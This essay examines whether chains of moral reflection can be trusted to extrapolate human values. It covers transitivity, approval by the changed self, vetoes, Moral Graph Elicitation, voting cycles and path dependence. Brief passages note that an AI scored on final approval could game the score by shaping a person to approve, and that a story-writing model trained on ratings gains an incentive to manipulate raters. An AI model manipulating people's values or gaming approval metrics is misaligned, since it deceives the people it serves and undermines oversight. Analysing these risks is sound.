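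The paradox helps explain why someone inspecting Armstrong's path, or Gandhi's, might not find a step that is clearly worse than its neighbors. It doesn't explain why each Gandhi accepts the next pill. A person removing grains has the same idea of a heap at the end as at the beginning, and can see that one grain isn't a heap. But by the fiftieth pill, Gandhi has lost part of what he would need to see how much he has changed.

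In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Two years of pain slightly milder than agony seem worse than one year of agony, and four years of pain slightly milder again seem worse than that. After 40 doublings, the pain has lasted about a trillion years but has faded to a faint itch. If each stage is worse than the one before, the itch should be worse than the year of agony. Rachels and Temkin think it isn't. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity, but a faint itch is not as bad as agony however long it lasts.

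The main reply, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C because of what "better than" means, just as with "taller than". If Temkin's judgments conflict, at least one of them must be false. It might be the last one, since nobody can imagine a trillion years of anything. Or it might be one of the earlier comparisons, hidden among similar ones as in the sorites paradox. Temkin can answer that this reply assumes what he denies. Still, the reply is attractive, because giving up the principle would make it very hard to choose sensibly among three or more options.

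Even if Broome's principle is right, it doesn't support premise 4, because it applies to one judge with one set of standards. If Ana at s₀ thought that s₁ was better than s₀, that s₂ was better than s₁, and so on up to s₃₀₀, she would have to think s₃₀₀ better than s₀. But in the chain, Ana makes each of those judgments at a different stage, and Ana at s₀ may disagree with the later ones. Similarly, the original Gandhi thinks taking the sixth pill is a mistake, so no Gandhi contradicts himself. The series can go wrong even if "better than" is transitive for the person at each stage.

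### Approval from the person who has changed

With the pills, Gandhi approves of each step both before and after taking it. In Carlsmith's example of the novel that turns altruists into egoists, the altruist refuses to read the book, but the egoist who has read it is grateful.

Carlsmith also describes a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to see the experience as the highest good, because it is so rewarding. The reward is the same kind they get from travel, good food or romantic love. Suppose you now care more about things other than pleasure, but learn that the machine would affect you in the same way. Perhaps it would give you an addiction that you happened to endorse. Or perhaps it would show you how good such experiences are, which you can't appreciate from outside.

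Carlsmith objects to settling such cases by asking the person who has been through the change, because that person's approval is too easy to get. If a process leaves someone caring above all about Y, they will probably be glad of the process, because it led them to pursue Y. Someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had shown you what really matters.

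Later judgments still provide some evidence. Suppose people later approve of 95% of the changes that improved their values and 80% of those that made them worse. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a change was an improvement should rise to only 54% on hearing that the person approves of it, but fall to 20% on hearing that the person regrets it. Regret is therefore much stronger evidence than approval. Even three hundred approvals in a row might add little, since one early influence could have caused them all. The calculation also assumes that "improved" means something other than "approved afterwards", and on some of the theories Carlsmith examines it may not.

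### Scoring a path from its last state

*Constructive Alignment* relies on this kind of approval because it measures reflective endorsement by how the person at the end judges the whole path. Their dissatisfaction is high if they would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and the AI's behavior is acceptable only if dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance.

The novel's reader, the contented machine user and the person who wants only paperclips would all pass easily. An AI could lower the score either by choosing a path that deserved approval or by producing a person who approved of the path taken. *Constructive Alignment* mentions an alternative that requires endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. This would help with changes that feel good only briefly, but it wouldn't stop the pills unless the period went back to the original Gandhi.

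Reflective endorsement is only one of the framework's five requirements, so the fairer test is whether the other four would catch these cases. One limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. A consistent egoist might satisfy this better than an altruist who often feels torn. Another forbids increasing a person's factual errors, but the novel contains no falsehoods. A third favors keeping options open when the AI is unsure what someone wants, which might count against the bliss machine if people rarely leave it.

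Bounded influence is the requirement most likely to work. It limits how far a person's expected preferences can differ, at any moment, from those they would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. Because the difference is measured from the baseline rather than from the previous step, this caps the total change, although *Constructive Alignment* presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With a baseline of no pills and a cap of five percentage points, Gandhi could take at most five pills, which is what the original Gandhi wanted.

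The framework also limits the sum of these gaps over time, which would penalize people for learning something important early. Suppose Ana learns something at step 1 that moves her 0.2 units from the baseline, and she stays there until step 300. The change adds 60 to her total (300 × 0.2). If she learned the same thing at step 300, it would add only 0.2.

*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges a deeper problem with the baseline. Comparing someone with how they would have been without intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but it doesn't work when their existing preferences involve serious harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Staying close to the baseline then means largely preserving those preferences.

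### Three possible judges

A designer who wants someone to approve the chain could ask the self just before each step, the final self, or the starting person.

The self just before a step is usually in the best position to understand it. With that self as judge, the altruist would be protected from the novel if the whole change came at once. If the novel worked gradually over 300 chapters, each slightly changed reader might be happy to start the next chapter. The judge could also look further ahead. Since every forecast in this section is correct, the model could show Gandhi where the whole series of pills leads before he takes the first, and he could refuse even that one. Alexander finds this refusal odd, because 99%-Gandhi would behave almost exactly like the original and have a million dollars to give away.

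The final self knows the most, including what it is like to live with the new values. But as the novel and the machine show, almost any process can produce a final self that approves of it.

The AI is supposed to act on behalf of the starting person, so it could show Ana the whole path, including the arguments at each step and a description of how she would live at the end, and let her reject it. This would stop the pills, the novel and Armstrong's seventh version. It is also close to how people think about their own values. Carlsmith points out that if a method of reflection you trust would make you give up something you cherish, you can treat this as a reason to doubt the method.

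A review like this is hard to do fairly. Ana may not be able to follow the later arguments without changing along the way, so someone has to summarize the steps for her, and how they summarize them could decide her answer.

One of Armstrong's commenters suggested simulating an argument between the first and last selves and accepting the change if the first is convinced. Another asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing. The first commenter then proposed banning any method that either self would call brainwashing if they knew all the facts. Someone else suggested a text channel limited to if-then statements with probabilities attached. Restrictions like these would make manipulation harder, but someone can still be misled by plain arguments if the other side is much better at choosing them.

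### The slaveholder's veto

The most serious objection to the starting person's review is that it would have blocked real moral progress. Suppose a slaveholder in 1800 agrees to hear out one of the people he enslaves, then reads about conditions on slave ships and gives up several beliefs that the evidence contradicts. Each time, he thinks a fair-minded man ought to take the next step. In the end he frees everyone he has enslaved and regards his former life as a crime. If someone had shown him this future at the beginning, he would have seen a poor man despised by his neighbors and would probably have refused to start.

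| Path | Self before each step | Final self | Starting person, seeing the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi's pills | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| The egoist novel | refuses | approves | refuses |
| Armstrong's seven steps | approves | approves | refuses |
| The slaveholder's reform | approves | approves | refuses |

Armstrong and the slaveholder get the same three verdicts. Anyone who relies only on these judges must therefore treat the two paths alike, either letting Armstrong destroy all life or leaving the slaveholder as he was. Telling the paths apart requires looking at something other than who approved.

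One of Armstrong's critics had the same worry. He pictured an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give Black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Yudkowsky takes the worry further by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who build an AI around extrapolated volition. If the design needed a Last Judge to inspect the outcome, he would advise them to add many safeguards, to keep them from discovering that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they imagined Islam triumphant and weren't tempted to interfere. It's easy to sympathize, but his advice denies the programmers any real review of where their own values lead, and we have no guarantee that our own objections to the future are better than theirs.

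How much we lose by allowing a veto depends partly on where reflection usually leads. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), a forum post, argues that most people, including dictators, would want a flourishing world if they were wiser, better informed and no longer fighting to keep power. If so, letting their present selves block the process would prevent a large improvement. Some commenters doubted this. One suggested that a religious zealot who wanted sinners to suffer might still want it after losing his belief in God, because the wish had become a goal in itself. Neither side has evidence about anyone who has reflected for that long.

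### Weaker vetoes

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that some racists may have no extrapolated volition towards giving up racism, and "we just have to accept that". This is less alarming if the veto covers only what an AI may do in that person's name. The slaveholder could refuse to let an AI speak for his reformed self, but this wouldn't entitle him to slaves, since the people he enslaves have wishes of their own. The arrangement would be much worse if the AI served only him.

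Designers could also treat the starting person's refusal as an alarm that pauses the chain and sends people back to check the steps, without settling the matter. The later selves could then answer, and what they say might matter as much as how far they have changed. Yudkowsky wanted warnings from distant future selves to keep more of their force than positive instructions do. The reformed slaveholder's message is mainly a warning to stop enslaving people, while the seventh Armstrong wants someone to carry out an enormous project. Yudkowsky's rule would therefore favor the slaveholder's reform, even though the three judges can't tell the cases apart. But the seventh Armstrong could rephrase his message as "stop animals from eating each other", so the rule needs a way to distinguish real prohibitions from projects phrased as prohibitions.

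Another approach is to distinguish the starting person's principles from their reaction to the outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI can see that Fred hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Fred may object to this prediction now, but a principle he already holds supports it. The slaveholder might have such a principle too, perhaps that nobody should suffer for another person's convenience.

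This is a promising way to use the starting person's values without letting every current opinion block a change. However, Carlsmith questions why someone's principles about their desires should always override those desires, when both are part of the same person. The slaveholder could also revise the principle when he sees where it leads, perhaps by deciding that it had only ever applied to people like him.

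### Fixed limits

Gandhi could take some of the pills and still avoid becoming a murderer. Alexander suggests he could swear to take only five. If he doesn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an option that stands out clearly enough for people to settle on it without discussion. The fence can be somewhat arbitrary, but it has to be hard to move, because 95%-Gandhi will want to build a new one at 90%.

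Alexander gives a more ordinary example in which he plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. If he treats midnight as the only limit he will keep, he has to choose between stopping then and probably playing all night. A limit of 12:10 would work less well because nothing distinguishes it from 12:20.

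The simplest fence for a chain of reflection is a maximum number of steps. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed allowing two or three steps between the real person and the values the AI acts on. The limit could change later if the person at that depth agreed. With so few steps, researchers could take people through all of them and ask them about the result. But letting the changed person move the limit brings back the problem of 95%-Gandhi, so today's Ana should at least have a say each time it moves.

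A fence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it would stop the slaveholder as readily as it would stop Armstrong, possibly at the point where the slaveholder treats people more kindly but still owns them. Fences around particular values might work better than a limit on depth. Ana could let her views on animals change freely but rule out any chain of steps that leads her to approve of killing people. That would have stopped Armstrong's seventh version and still allowed the slaveholder to reform. But she has to know in advance which values deserve protection, and the slaveholder would probably have wanted to protect property.

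### Judging the influence

The remaining option is to judge each change by how it came about, regardless of its result. Almost everyone would agree that changing someone's mind with true, relevant evidence is legitimate, and that changing it with a drug they didn't ask for is not. The chain needs a rule for the cases in between.

Carlsmith considers a test based on content. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, the fact that they convinced you of this particular thing is no reason to trust the change. The test rules out the pills and a hypnotist, but it also seems to rule out some normal attachments. You love your hometown and your family partly because they are yours, and you would have loved others if you had grown up with them. The test also misses influences that do depend on content, and the egoist novel may be one of them.

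In the slaveholder's case, much of the change depends on facts. He believed false things about the people he enslaved, and an outsider could check those beliefs without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. Armstrong's path involves hardly any factual corrections. From the third step onwards, most of the change comes from deciding that some distinction is too blurred to matter. This difference seems to be the best available way to separate the two cases. An inspector could ask how much of a change would disappear if the factual corrections were undone, and place less trust in whatever would remain.

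It won't settle everything, because the slaveholder also has to decide that other people's suffering matters as much as his own, and no fact forces him to. Someone has to judge that this is a good argument and that Armstrong's argument from blurred boundaries is a bad one. Similarly, Ana can check for herself what pigs feel and how farms keep them, but her earlier and later selves may never agree on whether equal suffering counts equally, whoever suffers.

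Researchers could test how readily people approve of changes in their views over a few real steps. They could give one group of volunteers balanced material and another group material chosen to push them in one direction, then ask everyone whether their views had improved. If both groups approved equally often, their approval would be weak evidence that the influence was fair. The researchers could then tell the second group how they had chosen the material and ask again. Changes that people still endorsed would deserve more trust, though the readers of Carlsmith's novel would presumably also still endorse their changes after learning how they had been influenced.

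## Joining steps endorsed by different people

Researchers can't ask Ana at step 250 whether she endorses her latest change, but they can ask living people who already hold views today's Ana might reach after a few steps. Ana could judge the first step, someone who already lives by the resulting value could judge the second, and so on. Each step would then have a real person's endorsement, though perhaps nobody would have endorsed the whole path.

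### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a version of this called Moral Graph Elicitation. They wanted a set of values for training chatbots and weren't forecasting anyone's reflection. In fact they contrast their method with CEV, which in their view treats people as black boxes. The procedure has five stages:

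1. A participant picks a contentious message that someone might send to a chatbot. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, interviews them about what the reply should take into account. If they answer with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves.
2. The model turns the interview into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The system merges cards that mean the same thing.
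3. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one card's value to another's.
4. Participants each read three stories and say whether the person became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an edge, an arrow from the first value to the second that applies in one context, such as "when motivation is an issue".

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something else. This definition is meant to exclude mere changes of interest. In the graph, igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline, but there is no arrow between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

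The trial involved 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, and typically took each person 15 minutes. The three messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 edges. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop of edges leading back to its start, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored those edges when they ranked the values.

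*OpenAI x DFT*, a first report on the trial from October 2023, describes a stricter rule than requiring a bare majority. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of 71 possible edges with enough votes, they dropped only two because of disagreement about direction. In some cases, Republicans and Democrats who had voted for different values agreed that a third was wiser than either.

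The group planned a second graph with 100 cases and participants from around the world, but the Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three work, lists no post up to February 2026 announcing one. Klingefjord writes in *Wise AI* that its next step was to generate synthetic data for training a model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the 2024 trial as a worked example. It suggests that a system could require each new value to be a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" on an old one, but describes this family of methods as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

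### Counting votes along a path

An invented example uses three values about food. Thrift means feeding a household well on little money, kindness means avoiding farms that cause needless pain, and restraint means not using animals at all. Ana starts from thrift and judges that a person who moved from thrift to kindness became wiser. Ben lives by kindness and thinks the same about a move from kindness to restraint. If most people agree with each of them, the graph contains thrift → kindness → restraint, even though nobody has asked Ana about restraint.

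Klingefjord and colleagues choose the winning value using PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by their links. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In the usual version, each value starts with the same score, say 1, and passes on 85% of its total score along its arrows. Thrift scores 1, kindness scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, and restraint scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57.

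Restraint therefore scores highest. Of its score, 0.72 (0.85²) comes from thrift through kindness, so the votes of people like Ana count towards a value they never considered. In this version, the number of people who voted for each arrow doesn't affect the scores. If 400 people had approved the first arrow and only five had voted on the second, a simple count would favor kindness, but the PageRank scores would be the same.

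The 85% factor also weakens votes from far away. A value ten steps back contributes 0.20 to the winner's score, and one fifty steps back contributes 0.0003. But in a single long chain, the last value still scores highest, if only by a tiny margin, so PageRank alone gives no reason to stop early.

In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) argue for counting votes this way. If Ana thinks Ben's value is wiser than her own, she implies that Ben is wise about this subject, so if Ben says that restraint is wiser still, she has reason to trust his judgment. They also propose an adjustable limit on how far up the graph to go, so that the result would be wiser than what most people would vote for but still recognizably based on what they contributed.

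This is persuasive when Ben's experience bears on the next step, since someone who has lived by kindness for years probably knows more than Ana about where it falls short. In the trial, for example, participants who said they had had or considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, that value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

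However, Ana endorsed a value, not Ben's judgment in general. She might admire how he shops and still think he is too easily swayed by whatever he read last. In the delegation proposal from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, people choose who makes the next decision. In the moral graph, a similar choice is inferred from a vote about a story, and Ana might not have made that choice if asked.

### What the trial tested

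Counting votes along a path assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, which in this case means that restraint has to be wiser than thrift. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and write that it seems to hold for at least one "step" but needs more research.

They support this with a question they asked after the main process. They showed each participant their own value and two of its neighbors in the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. Asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% of participants said it had.

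This suggests that most people don't mind seeing someone else's value placed above theirs. But a test of transitivity has to compare values two steps apart. Ben would have seen thrift below his value and restraint above it, and could have called this fair without considering a move directly from thrift to restraint. People can also think a position is fair without thinking it is correct, as when they accept losing a properly run election.

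An appendix instead describes the same 89% as people who endorsed the winning value in their branch of the graph over their own. That would be much better evidence, because the winning value could be several steps up. But the main text describes the question more fully, and in that description it concerns only immediate neighbors.

The near absence of cycles is also weaker evidence than it looks. A cycle appears only if people vote on the move that would close it, in this case from restraint back to thrift. There are 3,570 ways to pair 85 values, and the graph had 100 edges. Many of the other pairs would have made no sense to compare, but some might have revealed a conflict.

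A direct test would ask people who hold a value whether they approve of moving to one that is two, three or five steps further up. High approval of single steps guarantees little about approval of these longer moves. Suppose 80% of a population approves each step. Anyone with consistent views who approves every step on a path must also approve the whole change. At least 60% will approve every step on a two-step path, but possibly only 40% will on a three-step path, and perhaps nobody will on a five-step path. If 95% approve each step, a majority is guaranteed to approve the whole change on paths of up to nine steps.

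Temkin's examples suggest that real people's views may not be consistent in this way. Replacing people with AI judges may not help. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that Llama 4's choices between moral principles often didn't form a consistent order.

The guarantee also requires the same population to judge every arrow. In the trial, the software showed participants stories related to their own value, so the people who judged a move to restraint may mostly have been those whose values were already close to restraint. If a different group judges each arrow, every voter could approve the arrow they saw even though everyone who starts from thrift rejects restraint.

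### Judging a story and living through the change

For the move from discipline to curiosity, participants read a story whose narrator used to push themselves to stick to routines and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led the narrator to read for hours without needing discipline. The narrator concluded that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way.

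One could easily write the opposite story, in which someone follows their curiosity from one hobby to the next, finishes nothing, and discovers that a daily routine lets them get good at the thing they love most. If participants said that both narrators had become wiser, their votes would mostly measure how well GPT-4 writes. Klingefjord and colleagues had told it to make each transition seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases, and that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with participants' accounts of changes they have experienced.

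Researchers could measure the problem by commissioning stories in both directions for every pair of values, from several models and human writers, and showing each participant one at random. An arrow that participants endorsed regardless of who wrote the story would deserve much more trust. This matters more if developers train the story-writing model on participants' votes because, as one commenter pointed out in *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum discussion of the method, heavily optimizing text for high human ratings gives a model an incentive to manipulate the raters.

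Even a fair story leaves out most of what a person would learn by making the change. The astronomy story is about an adult with a free evening, but the case that prompted it involved a child who wouldn't do his homework. A parent who relied on curiosity for a year might find that it worked well for science but did nothing for spelling. They would also see how the change affected the rest of the family, which a participant reading for a minute or two can only guess.

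People who haven't made a change have one advantage in judging it, because it hasn't altered their standards in the way that Carlsmith's egoist novel alters its readers' standards. For the best evidence, people who have made the change would describe it, including any regrets, and people who haven't would judge the description. But even if both groups judged every step well, combining the steps could still go wrong.

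### Condorcet's cycle

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet discovered that a group can have circular preferences even if everyone in it is consistent. We can add a third person, Cleo, to the food example, who thinks thrift is the wisest value. She ranks restraint second and kindness last because, if people are going to worry about animals at all, she would rather they did it properly.

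| | Wisest | Middle | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | kindness | thrift | restraint |
| Ben | restraint | kindness | thrift |
| Cleo | thrift | restraint | kindness |

Ana and Ben approve a move from thrift to kindness. Ben and Cleo approve the next, from kindness to restraint. Then Cleo and Ana approve a move from restraint back to thrift. Meyer and Brown, in *Statistical mechanics of voting*, describe such a cycle as a series of offers to switch that a majority always accepts.

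If all three votes take place, the graph shows the cycle and PageRank gives the three values equal scores. If only the first two take place, the graph shows a clear path up to restraint, even though only Ben approved both steps and two of the three people consider restraint less wise than the thrift they started with.

Edelman and Klingefjord expect cycles to be rare because participants judge wisdom rather than their own interests. They see a cycle as a sign that groups are fighting over who wins, and recommend removing the votes involved and settling the matter some other way. Removing those votes is sensible, but a cycle can arise without such a fight. Cleo isn't protecting her own interests, and her ranking makes sense. Cycles are less likely when people rank values in similar ways, which a shared idea of wisdom may or may not lead them to do.

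### McKelvey's theorem

A cycle among three options can only lead back to one of the three. The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied what happens when the options are points in a space, such as all combinations of two weights, one for animal suffering and one for special ties to our own species.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have an ideal combination and prefer points closer to it. Their ideals form a triangle with sides one unit long, and the group's present view is at the center, 0.58 units from each ideal. The mirror image of the present view across the line through Ana's and Ben's ideals is exactly as far from those two ideals as the present view is. A point just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both ideals, so Ana and Ben prefer it and outvote Cleo, who ends up about twice as far from her ideal as before. Someone can then propose the same kind of move across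 the line through Ben's and Cleo's ideals, and then across the line through Cleo's and Ana's.

| Distance from ideal | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After a move that Ana and Ben approve | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| After a move that Ben and Cleo approve | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| After a move that Cleo and Ana approve | 1.53 | 2.08 | 1.15 |

After three moves, all three people are at least about twice as far from their ideals as they were at the start. A majority approved each move, but all three would vote to return to the starting point. More moves of the same kind take the group even further from their ideals.

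*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves that this result extends beyond triangles. If every point loses a majority vote to some other point, then a series of majority-approved moves can lead from any point to any other. In two or more dimensions, an unbeatable point is rare because people's ideals would have to be balanced around it almost exactly.

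The 1976 proof assumed that people judge options by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) makes the much weaker assumptions that preferences change continuously from point to point and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. A series of majority votes can then generally lead almost anywhere, even to points that everybody thinks are worse than some available alternative.

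The theorem shows that such a path exists, but somebody still has to find it and make the proposals in the right order. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), voters look ahead to later votes, but a proposer who chooses each offer after seeing the last vote still gets their favorite option, given enough rounds, if a majority can be tempted away from every other option.

GPT-4 proposes most of the steps in the moral graph. It selects which values could be wiser versions of others and writes the case for each move. Even without any intent to steer people, a consistent preference for one kind of story, such as stories in which people become gentler, would give the votes a direction that no participant chose.

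McKelvey's voters have fixed preferences, whereas participants may learn something from the stories. An arrow in the graph is also supposed to mean that the new value clarifies or balances the old one, which should rule out many moves that a majority would merely like. But this restriction comes from a prompt, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that participants always understand "wiser" as intended.

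### What keeps majorities from wandering

The problem disappears if people differ along only one dimension and each prefers options closer to their own position. The option closest to the middle voter then beats every other, a result that *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) credits to the economist Duncan Black. If Ana, Ben and Cleo disagreed only about how much weight animal suffering deserves, majority votes could take them to the middle view but no further. Majority votes can take them along other paths because they also disagree about special ties.

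Similar views also help when there are several dimensions. A median line has at least half of the ideals on each side, counting those on the line itself, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every such line. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that a smaller yolk makes the outcome harder to control. Moving a group towards the center is also much easier than moving it away, so they think a plausible series of votes will probably end near the middle.

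If the yolk has radius r, a single majority vote can take the group at most 2r further from the yolk's center. In the triangle r is 0.29, which is why the group could leave so quickly. If r were 0.01, getting one unit away would take at least 50 moves. A short chain would therefore stay close, but 300 moves could in principle take the group as far as six units away. A small yolk protects well against accidents, but less well against a long series of proposals that all push the same way.

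Rules about the agenda can help too. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. In the triangle, if the group votes first on position along the line from Ana's ideal to Ben's, and then on distance from that line, it settles halfway between the two ideals. Nobody ends up more than 0.87 units from their own ideal. Whoever frames the questions still has some power over the result, since dividing the issue differently would change it.

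Fixing the whole agenda in advance limits the proposer further when voters look ahead. According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the proposer can then do no better than their favorite among the options "uncovered" by the starting point. Roughly, an option is uncovered if it beats the starting point in a majority vote or beats another option that does, so the outcome is at most two majority votes from the starting point.

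The most obvious safeguard is to require more than a bare majority, as *OpenAI x DFT* did in part. This works well against short cycles. A person with consistent views must reject at least one move in any cycle, so average approval around a cycle of k moves can't exceed (k − 1)/k. Requiring more than two-thirds approval for each move rules out Condorcet's three-way cycle, and requiring more than 90% rules out every cycle of ten moves or fewer.

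But long cycles can occur under almost any approval threshold short of unanimity. Imagine 300 people and 300 values arranged in a ring. Each person thinks every clockwise move is an improvement except the one from the value they consider wisest to the one they consider least wise, and each person objects to a different move. From any starting value, the group can make 299 clockwise moves, each approved by 299 people. At the end, 299 people would rather be back where they started. Real opinions are unlikely to be arranged so neatly, but even 99% approval at every step doesn't guarantee that most people will prefer the result to the starting point.

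Klingefjord and colleagues hope a superintelligent AI could one day extend the moral graph by adding values and edges, which people or weaker AI systems would check. *OpenAI x DFT* sets three conditions for this. The AI's moral reasoning must be hard to counterfeit, people must still be able to check it, and a series of sound upgrades must not lead to a "biased or bizarre moral graph". McKelvey's theorem and the ring of 300 values suggest that majority votes on single steps can't guarantee the third condition, however carefully people check each step.

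It could help to hold votes on longer jumps, for example by asking people who hold the original value to compare it directly with the latest one every ten steps. In the ring, a single vote on the first and last values would expose the problem. These votes would have the same difficulty as the slaveholder's veto, so a rejection should prompt further investigation rather than settle the matter. But if the people at the start of a path have never seen the value at its end, the designers shouldn't count their votes as support for it.

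## When the order of the steps decides the endpoint

A person reflecting alone can have a problem much like the one with voting agendas, because the order in which they consider two arguments may affect how they judge each one.

Suppose Ana hears argument B, that equal suffering counts equally, before argument C, that special ties justify partiality. B fits what she already feels about dogs in pain, so she adopts it as a principle. When she hears C a week later, it sounds like an excuse people make for their favorites, and she allows only a small exception for family. If she hears C first instead, she decides that people owe more to those they are close to, and that this explains why dogs matter more than pigs. B then seems cold to her. She ends up with different principles in the two cases, even though she has heard the same arguments.

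Reflection is *path dependent* when the same person, given the same material by different routes, reaches different endpoints. In the notation used for chains, C(B(s₀)) and B(C(s₀)) are different states. Premise 5, that the endpoint doesn't depend much on the route, is then false.

### Steps that commute

Two steps *commute* if taking them in either order gives the same result. When a learner follows Bayes' rule, steps that each consist of learning a fact for certain commute. Suppose Ana starts with odds of 1 to 1 that pigs feel pain as intensely as dogs. She then learns two independent facts, one that is three times as likely if pigs do as if they don't, and one that is twice as likely. Her odds become 6 to 1 in either order, because 3 × 2 equals 2 × 3. The order wouldn't matter even if the facts bore on each other, because she would still end up judging by the same two facts.

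People are often still unsure after learning something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. An experience sets a new probability for some claim, and the person adjusts their other beliefs to fit. Suppose a video of a farm leaves Ana 80% sure that pigs feel pain as dogs do, and a skeptical article leaves her 40% sure. She finishes at 40% if she watches the video first, and at 80% if she reads the article first.

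The trouble comes from describing each experience by the percentage it leaves her at. We could instead describe it by how much it multiplies her odds. If her odds start at 1 to 1, the video multiplies them by 4, which gives 80%, and the article then divides them by 6, which gives 40%. If those multipliers stay fixed, she finishes at 40% in either order.

So the order can't matter if each step has the same strength whatever came before it. That may be roughly true of step A, in which Ana learns facts about farms, but it seems much less true of moral arguments. C is persuasive to someone looking for a way to explain her feelings about dogs, but much less so to someone who has just decided that such feelings are a bias.

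### Routes that part and meet again

Every route can reach the same endpoint even if the steps don't commute, because routes that separate can come back together later. Max Newman proved in 1942 that each starting point has exactly one endpoint if two conditions hold. First, whenever two different steps are possible from the same state, further steps can bring the results back to a common state. Second, the process always ends, reaching a state from which no step leads anywhere new.

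To prove this, suppose some state could lead to two different endpoints, by routes whose first steps go to x and y. Further steps can take both x and y to a common state, and from there to an endpoint. If x and y had only one possible endpoint each, it would have to be this one, and both routes would end there. So x or y must also have two possible endpoints. The same reasoning applies to that state, then to one of the states after it, and so on, which gives an endless sequence of steps. The second condition rules this out.

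The result fails without the second condition. Suppose Ana wavers between leaning towards equal suffering and leaning towards special ties, and can at any point settle for good on the view she is leaning towards. After any single fork, the two branches can still reach the same view, because she can waver back until she settles. But she can still end up settled on either view.

Moral reflection has trouble meeting both conditions at once. If Ana can hear each argument only once, the process has to end, but she might run out of steps before her two routes meet. Letting her return to old arguments as often as she likes gives the routes more chances to meet, but she might never finish. Step D, repairing contradictions, could help by making her notice that she dismissed C only because she heard it second. It could also make things worse if she repairs them by dropping whatever doesn't fit the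 principle she already has.

A weaker hope is that the routes finish close together, which would happen if later steps had a sensitivity factor well below 1.

### Simulated reflection

Step D is part of a process philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. A person alternately revises general principles and judgments about particular cases to fit each other, until nothing needs to change. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned this process into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

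The model's agent has a fixed list of sentences and a set of valid arguments that connect them. It starts with commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and looks for a theory, which is a few sentences that serve as principles. A score rewards theories that imply the commitments and little else and that derive a lot from few principles, and it rewards commitments that stay close to the original ones. The agent picks the highest-scoring theory for its current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The process always ends because there are finitely many states and the score never falls.

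That meets Newman's second condition, but one of the examples fails the first. In that example, the agent is committed to five sentences. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth. A rival principle, incompatible with the first, also implies three but contradicts a different one. Nothing favors either principle, so the program chooses at random, and the agent ends up with one of the two and drops the commitments that don't fit it. When Beisbart and colleagues reversed one of the five commitments, the tie disappeared and only one endpoint remained.

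Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions. Of the 26,000 simulations, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, meaning a state with the best possible score whose theory implies exactly the agent's commitments. In 10,440 of those (77%), every route led to the same equilibrium.

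Different starting positions led to the same endpoint much less often. Among 2,444 pairs in which each position had a single equilibrium, the two equilibria were identical in 648, about 27%. Reflection still brought the positions closer, as the share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both positions without contradiction, rose from 7% to 31%.

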